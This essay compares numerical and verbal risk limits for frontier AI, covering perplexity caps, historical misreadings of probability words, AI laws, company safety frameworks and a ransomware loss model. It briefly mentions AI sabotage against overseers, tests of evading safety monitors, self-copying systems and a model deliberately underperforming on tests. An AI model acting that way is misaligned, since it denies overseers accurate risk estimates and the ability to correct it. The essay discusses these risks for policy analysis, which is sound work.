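Pachocki argues that one figure can summarise general ability without reaching a ceiling the way ordinary tests do, and can warn of new abilities before anyone has a test for them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR, who calls the figure a natural metric for setting limits. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, OpenAI's own published results cover 13 models tested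 on a fixed sample of its code, and the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, one of which is that developers could easily game it. By 机器之心's account, a developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, or let the test text's format drift from the training text's. Any of these could worsen the loss without weakening the finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so worsening it would cost the developer almost nothing. If the limit used a finished model's score on a wide range of tasks, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie to stay under it.

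Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a cruder example. A developer could build an extremely capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. An auditor would notice that, but Larsen and colleagues expect there are subtler versions. They add that it may be unclear what counts as gaming, for instance if a company has switched to a different training objective.

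Even honest figures from two companies may not be comparable. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 30. A model that divides the passage into 15 tokens has a log-perplexity of 2, while one that divides it into 20 has a log-perplexity of 1.5 and looks more capable. A developer near the limit could therefore make its model look less capable by switching to longer tokens, unless the rules measured loss per letter.

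Another drawback Kaplan identifies is that pretraining loss leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compares OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

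A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. Kaplan still worries that such a limit would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, where flawed training environments can do more damage.

Some of this applies only to a limit based on perplexity alone. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Larsen and colleagues note that he himself raised the gap in coverage and the difficulty of comparing companies. No one has gamed such a limit, because none exists. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be set, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. But Kaplan's point about cost applies well beyond perplexity. Customers won't notice which weather station a drone maker used or how many world models it tried, so lowering a proven bound in these ways is nearly free too.

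### Making the figure harder to game

A regulator could take some choices away from developers by writing the specification, listing the hazards that every world model must include, and requiring every bound to cover a full year. This would largely deal with narrow specifications and short periods. It would do less about the world model, because the developer understands the system best and the regulator would need the developer's help. Detailed rules also encourage the search for loopholes that Porter described in taxation. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Behn, Haselmann and Vig conclude that simpler and more transparent rules would do more for financial stability than further complexity. However, a simple rule may treat a safe system and a dangerous one alike.

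The selection error in the ten-model example disappears if the developer has to name one model before seeing any results, much as medical researchers register a trial's main outcome in advance. The bound would still typically be wrong by a factor of ten, but it would be as likely to overstate the risk as to understate it. Averaging all ten bounds on the logarithmic scale would reduce the typical error to about a factor of two. A very cautious regulator could use the highest of the ten bounds, which would understate the risk only if all ten were too low, a chance of 1 in 1,024. However, the regulator would then reject many acceptable systems.

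Registration is easy to evade if a developer can test models privately and register only the one with the lowest bound. To prevent this, the regulator would have to choose the model itself or have access to records of every attempt. Registration also doesn't prevent selection between companies. If ten companies with equally risky systems each try and register only one model, and the regulator approves the one with the lowest bound, that bound will typically be 35 times too low.

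Using several measures helps if a trick that improves one of them leaves the others unchanged. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A capability score would have caught o3, which a limit on loss alone would have missed. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly wants people to track how much AI contributes to building new models and whether monitoring is improving.

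Using more measures also gives some protection when one of them stops working even though nobody has gamed it. Laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ training operations as a threshold for identifying frontier models. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 needed fewer, including some that were the most capable of their time. Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, and Anthropic has asked for a lower threshold.

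Outsiders could also build their own world model from the same data and check whether they get a similar bound, or read a company's training code to look for the tricks that Kaplan describes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations in the company and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

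Giving evaluators access doesn't guarantee that anyone else can check their work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. This is much better than relying on the company's word, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see.

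### Gaming a standard written in words

Developers would still have an incentive to understate risk if they didn't have to give a number. Larsen and colleagues consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write "a viable safety case", because perplexity is at least a concrete metric. A developer that needs a rating of "low risk" can ask ten consultants and submit the most optimistic report, just as it could submit the lowest of ten bounds, but with the rating no one could later calculate how much optimism this had added. If the German banks had told their regulator only that certain borrowers were "low risk", a default rate of 2% would not clearly have contradicted them, and Behn and colleagues could not have measured the gap between the banks' estimates and actual defaults.

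## Whether verbal risk ratings hide disagreement

A developer could look for consultants who will write "low risk", but honest assessors can also mislead one another with such phrases. Several may agree on a phrase and sign a report without noticing that they mean different things by it.

### A "serious possibility" of invasion

In March 1951 US intelligence agencies reported that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year was "a serious possibility". The Board of National Estimates had agreed on the wording. Sherman Kent, a member of the board, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, whose staff had assumed much lower odds.

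Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant, and each gave a different answer, from about 20% to 80%. They had worked through the draft together without discovering this. It was the office's 29th estimate, and Kent wondered whether they had spent five months only seeming to agree.

Kent and a colleague tried to fix the meanings of such phrases. They began with 11 levels of probability but decided their evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions. They settled on five, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6 points) to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take about 5). Opponents, whom Kent called "poets", objected that this gave language a bogus precision and that many readers would miss the intended meaning. Kent reluctantly accepted the point about readers and gave up on getting everyone to use one vocabulary.

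This is one man's recollection, more than a decade later, of an unusually vague phrase. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* describes a survey that found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms.

### The "fair chance" given to a Cuban invasion

In February 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers, reviewed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro. They wrote that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that the Chiefs had privately agreed on a probability of about 30%, but President Kennedy thought the phrase meant the odds were favourable. The general who wrote the report had expected readers to take it as "not too good". The invasion went ahead at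 the Bay of Pigs that April and failed.

A number might have prevented the misunderstanding, but it would not have solved every problem with the Chiefs' advice. *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs* (Bates and Rosenbloom, 1998) explains that the Chiefs muted their doubts because they thought it was not their place to criticise a CIA operation. The phrase also described an earlier plan to land near the city of Trinidad, which Kennedy rejected as too conspicuous.

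Later that month, officers who inspected the exiles' training camp put the odds against surprising Castro at about 85 to 15 and said the landing would fail without surprise. Together, those statements imply at most a 15% chance of success. The Chiefs apparently discounted the danger, and their next report to Kennedy was still fairly optimistic.

### How readers interpret the climate panel's words

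The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, publishes numerical definitions of its probability words. For example, "very likely" means above 90% and "very unlikely" means below 10%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understood the words as defined. The researchers showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and asked what probability the IPCC had intended in each.

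Some volunteers saw only the sentences, others could also consult the definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each phrase. Printing the range reduced the share of estimates outside the panel's definitions from 53% to 41%. The median reading of "very unlikely" fell from 33% to 17%, still above the panel's range. A quarter of the volunteers thought "very likely" meant less than 70%.

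*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a larger study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. One group had the definitions in a separate table, and the other saw the range beside the phrase.

| Phrase | Panel's meaning | Correct readings, separate table | Correct readings, range beside phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 16% | 32% |
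| Unlikely | Below 33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 19% | 37% |

Printing the range beside the two extreme phrases roughly doubled how often people read them correctly. Most people who read "very likely (greater than 90%)" still gave an estimate outside that range. One of the researchers suggested that people's opinions influenced their answers, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. But in the Illinois study, attitudes to climate change did not explain the differences.

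Budescu also recommends redefining the words to match how people ordinarily use them. In Australian and British samples, definitions based on Americans' everyday usage matched about 40% of readers' interpretations, compared with 26% for the panel's definitions. New definitions would help less with AI safety, where the probabilities that matter may be far below what people ordinarily mean by "very unlikely". The panel's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, including both one in 200 and one in a billion.

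These experiments measure how much readers differ, so they are only indirect evidence about the people who write the reports. But Budescu and colleagues note that scientists' own probabilities can vary considerably, and that verbal terms help to "bridge over the disagreements among the authors". Verbal terms therefore make it easier for a committee to publish a joint conclusion, but readers can't tell how much its members disagreed.

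Budescu and colleagues propose keeping the words and using the width of the printed range to show the degree of consensus. One finding might be "likely (66%–85%)" and another "likely (80%–90%)". Their Illinois volunteers did respond to width. Those who saw narrower ranges thought "very likely" covered 11 percentage points, compared with 23 for those who saw the panel's standard ranges. Readers of unemployment figures, by contrast, hardly noticed when van der Bles and colleagues changed the width of a range. The Illinois volunteers may have paid more attention because they had to state the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant.

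### Three reviewers who sign the same sentence

Suppose a certain failure of an AI system would kill 10,000 people. Three reviewers sign a statement that the risk of this happening within a year is "very low", but each has a different probability in mind.

| Reviewer | Intended probability | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 20 | 500 |
| Second | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Third | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |

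The expected harm differs by a factor of 5,000. An official dictionary of probability terms like the climate panel's would not have exposed the disagreement, because all three probabilities are below 10% and so count as "very unlikely".

If the reviewers had written down their numbers, a regulator who allows a risk of at most 1 in 500 would have seen that one of them thought the system 25 times too dangerous, and could have asked why. Perhaps that reviewer knows of a hazard that the others missed. Or the reviewers may be estimating different things, such as the risk over a year and the risk over the system's lifetime. Budescu and colleagues similarly warn that readers of a climate forecast about a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation may disagree about what counts as large and abrupt as well as about how likely it is.

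### What forecasters lose when numbers become words

Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when a few verbal categories replace the numbers. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 380 questions concerned events such as elections and nuclear tests.

They scored each forecast by squaring its distance from what happened, so lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores 0.4², or 0.16, if the event occurs and 0.6², or 0.36, if it doesn't. They then replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its verbal category and scored it again. On a scale of low, moderate and high, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. "Superforecasters" are the top 2% of performers.

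| Verbal scale | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Average increase in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 31% | 562% |
| Three levels | 12% | 236% |
| Seven equal levels | 1.9% | 40% |
| Seven levels, as US intelligence defines them | 0.7% | 6% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their original errors were small. For forecasters as a whole, a three-level scale loses a good deal of accuracy, but a well-designed seven-level scale loses very little. Words would probably do worse in practice, because Friedman and colleagues assumed that every reader would interpret a word as the midpoint of its category, and the climate experiments show that readers don't.

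Friedman and colleagues found that education and numeracy did not predict who could use fine distinctions once they accounted for forecasting skill. An hour's training in probability helped, as did working in a team.

Precise numbers helped less at the extremes, where most safety claims lie. When Friedman and colleagues replaced every forecast below about 14% with roughly 7%, the average error rose by 3.4%, but the median error fell by 0.5%. Under a scoring rule that penalises confident mistakes more severely, the median score improved by 7.5%. This suggests that many forecasters were too confident when they gave very low probabilities. Superforecasters still did worse when their extreme forecasts were rounded, so the value of a very low number depends on who produced it.

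A forecasting record would be a poor way to decide which of the three reviewers to believe. People made the tournament's forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed, and within a few years there were hundreds of outcomes to score. Catastrophic AI failures should be far too rare to provide that many outcomes. The scoring rule also barely penalizes errors in very small probabilities. If the true risk is 1 in 100,000, a reviewer who says 1 in 1,000 overstates the expected deaths a hundredfold, but the error worsens the expected score by only about one millionth. Saying 50% when the true probability is 60% worsens it by 0.01, about 10,000 times as much.

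### How an average can bury dissent

Readers can see disagreement in numerical estimates only if they see each person's figure. If members of Kent's board had averaged their answers of 20% and 80%, they would have reported 50%, and readers could not have told whether the members disagreed or all believed 50%.

For the three reviewers, the result also depends on the kind of average:

- The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 59. This is the right figure if each reviewer is equally likely to be correct, and 98% of it comes from the first reviewer's estimate.
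- The median is 1 in 1,000.
- The geometric mean, which averages the estimates on a logarithmic scale, is about 1 in 1,260.

The regulator with a limit of 1 in 500 would reject the system using the arithmetic mean and approve it using either of the other two methods. A developer who could choose the method after seeing the estimates could cut the reported risk by a factor of 21 without anyone changing their estimate.

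Pressure to reach a consensus can also hide disagreement. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer assessors to agree on their confidence judgements where possible. The three reviewers' estimates have a standard deviation of less than three percentage points, so they would count as agreeing from the start under the ten-point rule that Barrett and colleagues set for their panel of language models. A panel that deals with very small risks should instead measure disagreement by the ratios between estimates.

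Averaging can still be useful. The team whose data Friedman and colleagues used won the forecasting tournament by pooling many people's forecasts, giving more weight to forecasters with better records, and then making the combined forecast more extreme. A regulator can use an average to make a decision and still publish the individual estimates behind it.

Verbal ratings can also reveal disagreement if each party gives its own. In a 2017 report on Russian interference in the US presidential election, the CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had only "moderate confidence". Readers could see that the agencies disagreed, though not by how much.

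### Saying how far an estimate might move

A careful assessor may hesitate to write "12%" for a guess, because readers tend to take exact figures as a sign of knowledge, and write "fairly unlikely" instead. *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, argues that this discards information, and that the assessor should give the precise estimate and say how much more thought would be likely to change it. In the essay's example, an assessor gives a 12% chance that the UN will declare a famine in South Sudan this year, and expects that five more hours of work would change the figure by six points.

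An estimate is resilient if further investigation would probably leave it about the same. Someone may give a 50% chance that a coin will land heads and a 50% chance that it is morning in a town they have never heard of, and "about even" describes both estimates equally well. More research will hardly change the first, but a quick search will move the second to nearly 0% or 100%.

Two reviewers might both estimate an AI system's risk at 1 in 1,000, one after studying its world model for a year and the other after studying it for an afternoon. If the second reviewer expects another month of work to change the estimate by a factor of 30, the regulator has a good reason to pay for that work before deciding.

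Asking about future changes can also expose a contradiction. Today's estimate should equal the average of the estimates a reviewer might reach later, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a reviewer puts the risk at one in a million, but admits a 1% chance that further study would raise it to 1 in 100. That possibility alone contributes

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000, so the reviewer's estimate should already be at least 100 times higher.

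Unlike the probability of a catastrophe, a reviewer's prediction about their own future estimate is easy to check. The reviewer does the extra month's work, and the regulator sees how far the figure moved. But this only tests how well reviewers predict their own revisions, so a stubborn reviewer who never changes an inaccurate figure would pass every time. A regulator could partly correct for this by asking how far a new panel of experts would probably differ from the reviewer's estimate, and then convening one.

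### Dangers that nobody has listed

More research may not settle an estimate if nobody knows everything that could go wrong. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the central difficulty with frontier AI. Doctors testing a new drug for liver damage know what liver damage looks like and mainly need to find out how often it occurs. With AI, analysts cannot list all the relevant catastrophes, and the paper argues that probabilities then lose much of their meaning.

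They still want numbers, but only after people have described particular catastrophes in detail. One team would write the scenarios, and insurance specialists would independently estimate their probabilities and costs. They model this on an exercise in which the US government asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta. The instructions specified the street corner, the amount of radioactive caesium and the direction of the wind.

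This would make disagreements easier to interpret, because if three reviewers give different probabilities for the same detailed scenario, they can't simply have had different events in mind. Carpenter and colleagues expect repeated rounds to identify more dangers, but some would still be missed.

Kent's rule was to call an event "possible", with no adjective, when nobody could estimate its odds. Reviewers could similarly give a number for the scenarios they have examined and state that they cannot estimate the rest. The regulator would still have to decide how much risk to add for the remaining scenarios, because leaving them out of the total would treat their risk as zero.

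## Numbers, words and accountability in AI rules and company policies

The main rules on frontier AI in Europe and the United States leave most such decisions to the developer. Some put a figure on how much harm counts as a catastrophe, and one requires measurable signs of dangerous abilities, but none sets a maximum probability of catastrophe.

### What the EU, California and New York require

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers to the public. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025.

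The code's chapter on safety and security comes closest to requiring a probability. Signatories must estimate the likelihood and severity of harm from each systemic risk. But they may use numbers or words, and the code's examples include a score of "moderate", so a company can comply without stating a probability.

The code is stricter about thresholds. It names four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over an AI system; and harmful manipulation. For each, a company must define measurable levels of risk in terms of what a model can do. For example, "solves 30 of these 40 hacking tasks" would be measurable, unlike "greatly helps hackers". The company chooses the levels and must justify them.

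It must also give the EU's AI Office its reasons for accepting the remaining risk and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. This resembles listing the defeaters of a safety case in advance. However, the public may see only a summary, and the code requires publishing one only where doing so helps to assess or reduce the risks.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to certain kinds of disaster. The disaster must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in property damage. The law doesn't specify how probable such a disaster must be for the risk to count as material.

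SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it "approaches" a list of matters, including how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The law doesn't set those thresholds, require them to include numbers, or forbid the release of a model that crosses one. But the developer must follow its own framework, and each violation can cost it up to $1m. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company can clearly break a promise to stop if a model solves 30 of 40 tasks, but it can hardly break a promise to "consider" more safeguards, so the fine gives a cautious company a reason to write vaguely.

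New York's legislature passed a stronger rule in June 2025, the RAISE Act, which would have prohibited releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1bn in damage. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing amendments that brought it close to California's law, and neither version contains a probability.

| Rule | How much harm counts | Probability | Threshold for action |
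|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Large-scale harm, with no single figure | An estimate, in numbers or words | Measurable capability levels that the company chooses |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn in damage | No figure; "foreseeable and material" | The company describes its own approach |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1bn in damage | No figure; "unreasonable" | The company writes its own safety protocol |

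US aviation rules require that a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing be "extremely improbable", which official guidance interprets as less than one per billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites this as the kind of concrete limit that regulators can enforce. A manufacturer that calculates one such failure per 100 million hours knows that its design's failure rate is ten times the limit. The text of the two state laws gives no such number for "material" or "unreasonable".

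### Twelve company frameworks, graded

Because so much depends on the companies' own frameworks, Stelling and colleagues used 65 criteria to grade the 12 that companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that promotes the risk management methods of industries such as nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

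The frameworks did especially badly on measuring risk:

| What the graders looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| A limit on risk that combines probability and severity | No company had one |
| Numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 8 of 12 scored 10% or less |
| Numerical standards for safeguards against misuse | No company scored above 10% |
| Reasons to think the thresholds keep risk within the company's limit | No company scored above 50% |

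OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. It did set a numerical threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model would cross it by helping to produce a full generation of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

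Some companies gave reasons for relying on judgement. Google DeepMind set no criteria for acceptable risk for its thresholds on misaligned models because it described those thresholds as exploratory. Cohere left out some dangers, including AI systems that copy themselves, because it considered the methods for studying their likelihood immature. Meta hoped that publishing its approach would encourage research on how to quantify risks and benefits.

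These are fair reasons for not publishing the probability of a catastrophe, but they don't explain the lack of numbers for safeguards, which companies can test today. A company could promise that fewer than 1% of a standard set of attacks will get past its safeguards, and an outside tester could try to prove that claim wrong.

xAI's experience suggests why a company might prefer not to set specific capability thresholds. Its draft framework contained them, but the final version, released in August 2025, did not. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. Outsiders could see this only because the draft had included thresholds, though xAI may have had good reasons for removing them.

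The grades need some caution too. Companies get credit for making a commitment, whatever its quality, so one could set a threshold far too high and still score well. The criteria come from SaferAI's own earlier proposal, which favours numbers, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy it replaced in February 2026. Each overall percentage is a weighted average of judgements, not a measure of how safe a company's models are. But Stelling and colleagues published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company can identify the exact judgement it disputes.

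### "Very low but not negligible"

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here meant the model acting on its own, against the wishes of the people in charge, in ways that could contribute to a later catastrophe.

An outside reader can examine much of the argument behind the rating. Anthropic argued, among other things, that the model showed no sign of consistent dangerous goals and would struggle to carry out serious sabotage unnoticed. A critic can suggest a route to sabotage that Anthropic missed, and researchers can run their own tests on the public model. Outsiders cannot repeat tests that depend on Anthropic's internal systems, such as tests of whether its monitoring would catch a model misbehaving there.

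The rating is almost impossible to contradict, because people can mean very different probabilities by "very low". In 2025 Anthropic had used nearly the same words about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, so readers can't tell from the rating alone whether the risk rose between the two. A government also can't add such ratings together, as it could with numerical estimates. If ten companies each ran a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of catastrophe, the total would be about 1% a year.

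A number would also matter in a legal dispute. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. If a company publishes "very low" while its own staff estimate the risk at 1 in 20, its lawyers can argue that 5% is low. If it had instead published 1 in 10,000, the internal estimate would contradict the published one, and a prosecutor could show that the public had been misled without waiting for a disaster.

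### From hacking tests to a yearly loss

For most AI risks, a developer that wanted to publish a number would have to build one from test results and expert opinion. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI propose a method with six steps:

1. Choose specific scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
2. Break each scenario into parts that someone can estimate: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success does.
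3. Estimate each part for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI.
4. Pick tests of AI ability that indicate how much AI would help with each part.
5. Ask experts what each part would become if attackers had an AI system that could solve test tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation. A computer draws a value for each part from an expert's range, calculates the loss, and repeats this many times.

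Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In one, criminal groups of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal and encrypt their files, and demand a ransom. An attack has to get through nine stages at which it could fail, from breaking in to encrypting the data. Without AI, the most likely chances of success at these stages multiply to

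0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.064.

With 10 such groups, 200 attempts per group each year and about $0.8m of damage per success, the expected loss is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8m = $102m a year.

To estimate the effect of AI, they used two sets of tasks. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench of real software flaws that people had reported for rewards. The simulation then gave these yearly losses:

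| AI available to the attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best of October 2025 | $8.8m | $103m | $1.75bn |
| A system that solves every task in both sets | $30m | $196m | $2.9bn |

The top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom. The range reflects uncertainty about the average yearly loss, not how much losses will vary from year to year.

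The $103m and the $102m are different kinds of figure, so their closeness does not show that AI made no difference. The $102m comes from multiplying most likely values, while the $103m is the peak of a skewed distribution with a long tail of large losses. When Murray and colleagues compared averages, the AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, including this one.

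### Whose estimates went into the figure

The ranges in the table came from simulated experts. Murray and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas and asked each for estimates. For the ransomware scenario, they compared these estimates with those of nine human specialists, out of 43 they had approached. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans predicted much larger increases in the total loss, sometimes more than ten times larger. Even a 200-fold range therefore leaves out some of the disagreement.

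The simulated experts also made errors, sometimes predicting less harm from a more capable AI system. In two scenarios, the expected loss fell when attackers gained AI, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those for a world without AI, which cut off the tail of very costly attacks. One of the humans made a similar error, giving an estimate for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they ignored the starting value.

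A small experiment suggests that reviewers can catch bad inputs if they see the reasoning. Murray and colleagues altered three of twelve probabilities, wrote a plausible justification for each, and sent the set to a cybersecurity expert. They lowered one of them, the chance that attackers could collect valuable files, from 90% to 25%. The expert objected to all three changes. But the experiment tested only one person, who knew that some values might be false, so it is weak evidence of how a busy official would do.

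Other assumptions could matter more than any single input. The ransomware model assumes that criminals can get past every safeguard on the AI system and that defenders don't improve. For simplicity, the method gives zero probability to routes to harm that nobody has modelled. It also assumes that the test scores are accurate. If testers failed to bring out a model's full abilities, or the model deliberately underperformed, every scenario would understate the risk. Murray and colleagues expect that in a larger set of models this possibility would outweigh every other input. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions at present.

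### Could anything prove the number wrong?

Murray and colleagues argue that numbers make it easier to learn from mistakes. If a model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and the loss statistics don't change, its builders have to explain why. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to test.

For ransomware this is only partly true, because the estimate is so wide that few plausible outcomes would contradict it. A loss of either $50m or $1bn next year would fit the range for the AI of October 2025. The underlying statistics are also volatile. In one survey, the average ransom payment halved between 2024 and 2025.

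It is easier to dispute the parts. The model assumes, from two sources, that about 30% of victims pay. A third source reported that 56% had paid and got their data back, though it may have asked only about each company's worst attack. With an average payment of $550,000 and recovery costs of $650,000, the cost of a successful attack is

0.30 × $550,000 + $650,000 = $815,000.

At 56%, it would be $958,000, about 18% more. A critic can therefore show how much the disagreement matters, and a better survey could settle it. If the claim were only that ransomware poses "a high risk", the critic could not make this calculation.

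Rare disasters are a harder case, because a good record hardly helps in choosing between two estimates. Suppose a developer puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year, and a critic puts it at 1 in 100. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99% if the developer is right and 90% if the critic is. Someone who at first thought the two equally likely to be right should still give the critic a 48% chance after those ten years. A catastrophe within the ten years would raise the critic's chance to about 91%, but that evidence would come too late to be of much use.

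A number can reduce accountability by protecting the official who relied on it. After an accident, the official can say the estimate was below the limit, the developer can say it met the official's limit, and the modellers can say they warned against using their figures for decisions. An official who has to write "I accept this risk because the benefits are worth it" has nobody else to blame. Porter's history of the Army Corps of Engineers suggests that officials who are vulnerable to criticism find the protection of numbers attractive.

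### Estimates that inform a decision without settling it

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a compromise. It distinguishes a risk threshold, which limits the probability or expected amount of harm, from a capability threshold, which describes an ability that a model must not have without stronger safeguards. A risk threshold might prohibit an AI system from raising the likelihood of a certain amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

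Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because harm is what people care about, but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to do with a model. If risk estimates become more reliable, companies should use them more directly in these decisions. They also regard governments as the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

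In the ransomware case, a government might tolerate an expected loss of $500m a year. Modellers would work out how hard a hacking task an AI system would have to solve to bring the estimated loss too close to that limit. The company would then test whether its new model could solve that task. Other people with access to the model could repeat the test, and nobody would have to produce a new estimate of the total loss under pressure just before a release.

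The government would also have to decide how sure it wants to be that losses will stay within the limit. With the AI of October 2025, the most likely loss is $103m, well within a limit of $500m, but the 95th percentile is $1.75bn, more than three times that limit. Judged by the 95th percentile, that AI was already too capable to release without better safeguards.

This arrangement makes the release decision easier to check, but it can hide the guesswork behind it. The result "the model failed task 27" doesn't show that somebody chose task 27 using an uncertain estimate. If that estimate was ten times too low, every later decision will rest on the same error. The company would need to publish how it derived the threshold and repeat the derivation as attackers and defences change. Developers would also have an incentive to game the test, as they would with a limit on perplexity.

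Leaving the final decision to officials' judgement also has a drawback, because they could ignore an inconvenient estimate. One safeguard would be to let them depart from an estimate only if they publish and sign their reasons.

### What to publish beside the figure

For outsiders to contest a risk figure, the developer would have to disclose at least:

- **the exact claim**, including the kind of harm, the period, the systems it covers, and whether it is a conditional bound or an estimate of overall risk
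- **every input**, with its source and the reasoning behind it
- **each assessor's own estimate**, and how the developer combined them
- **discarded calculations**, so that readers can see whether the developer chose the most flattering one
- **omissions**, and how much risk the developer added for them
- **evidence that would change the figure**, such as a particular test result or type of incident
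- **the person who accepted the risk**, and why

Most of this could accompany a verbal rating too. A rating of "very low" with all its reasons attached would give critics far more to examine than a bare "one in a million", but they still could not tell whether the total exceeds a limit.

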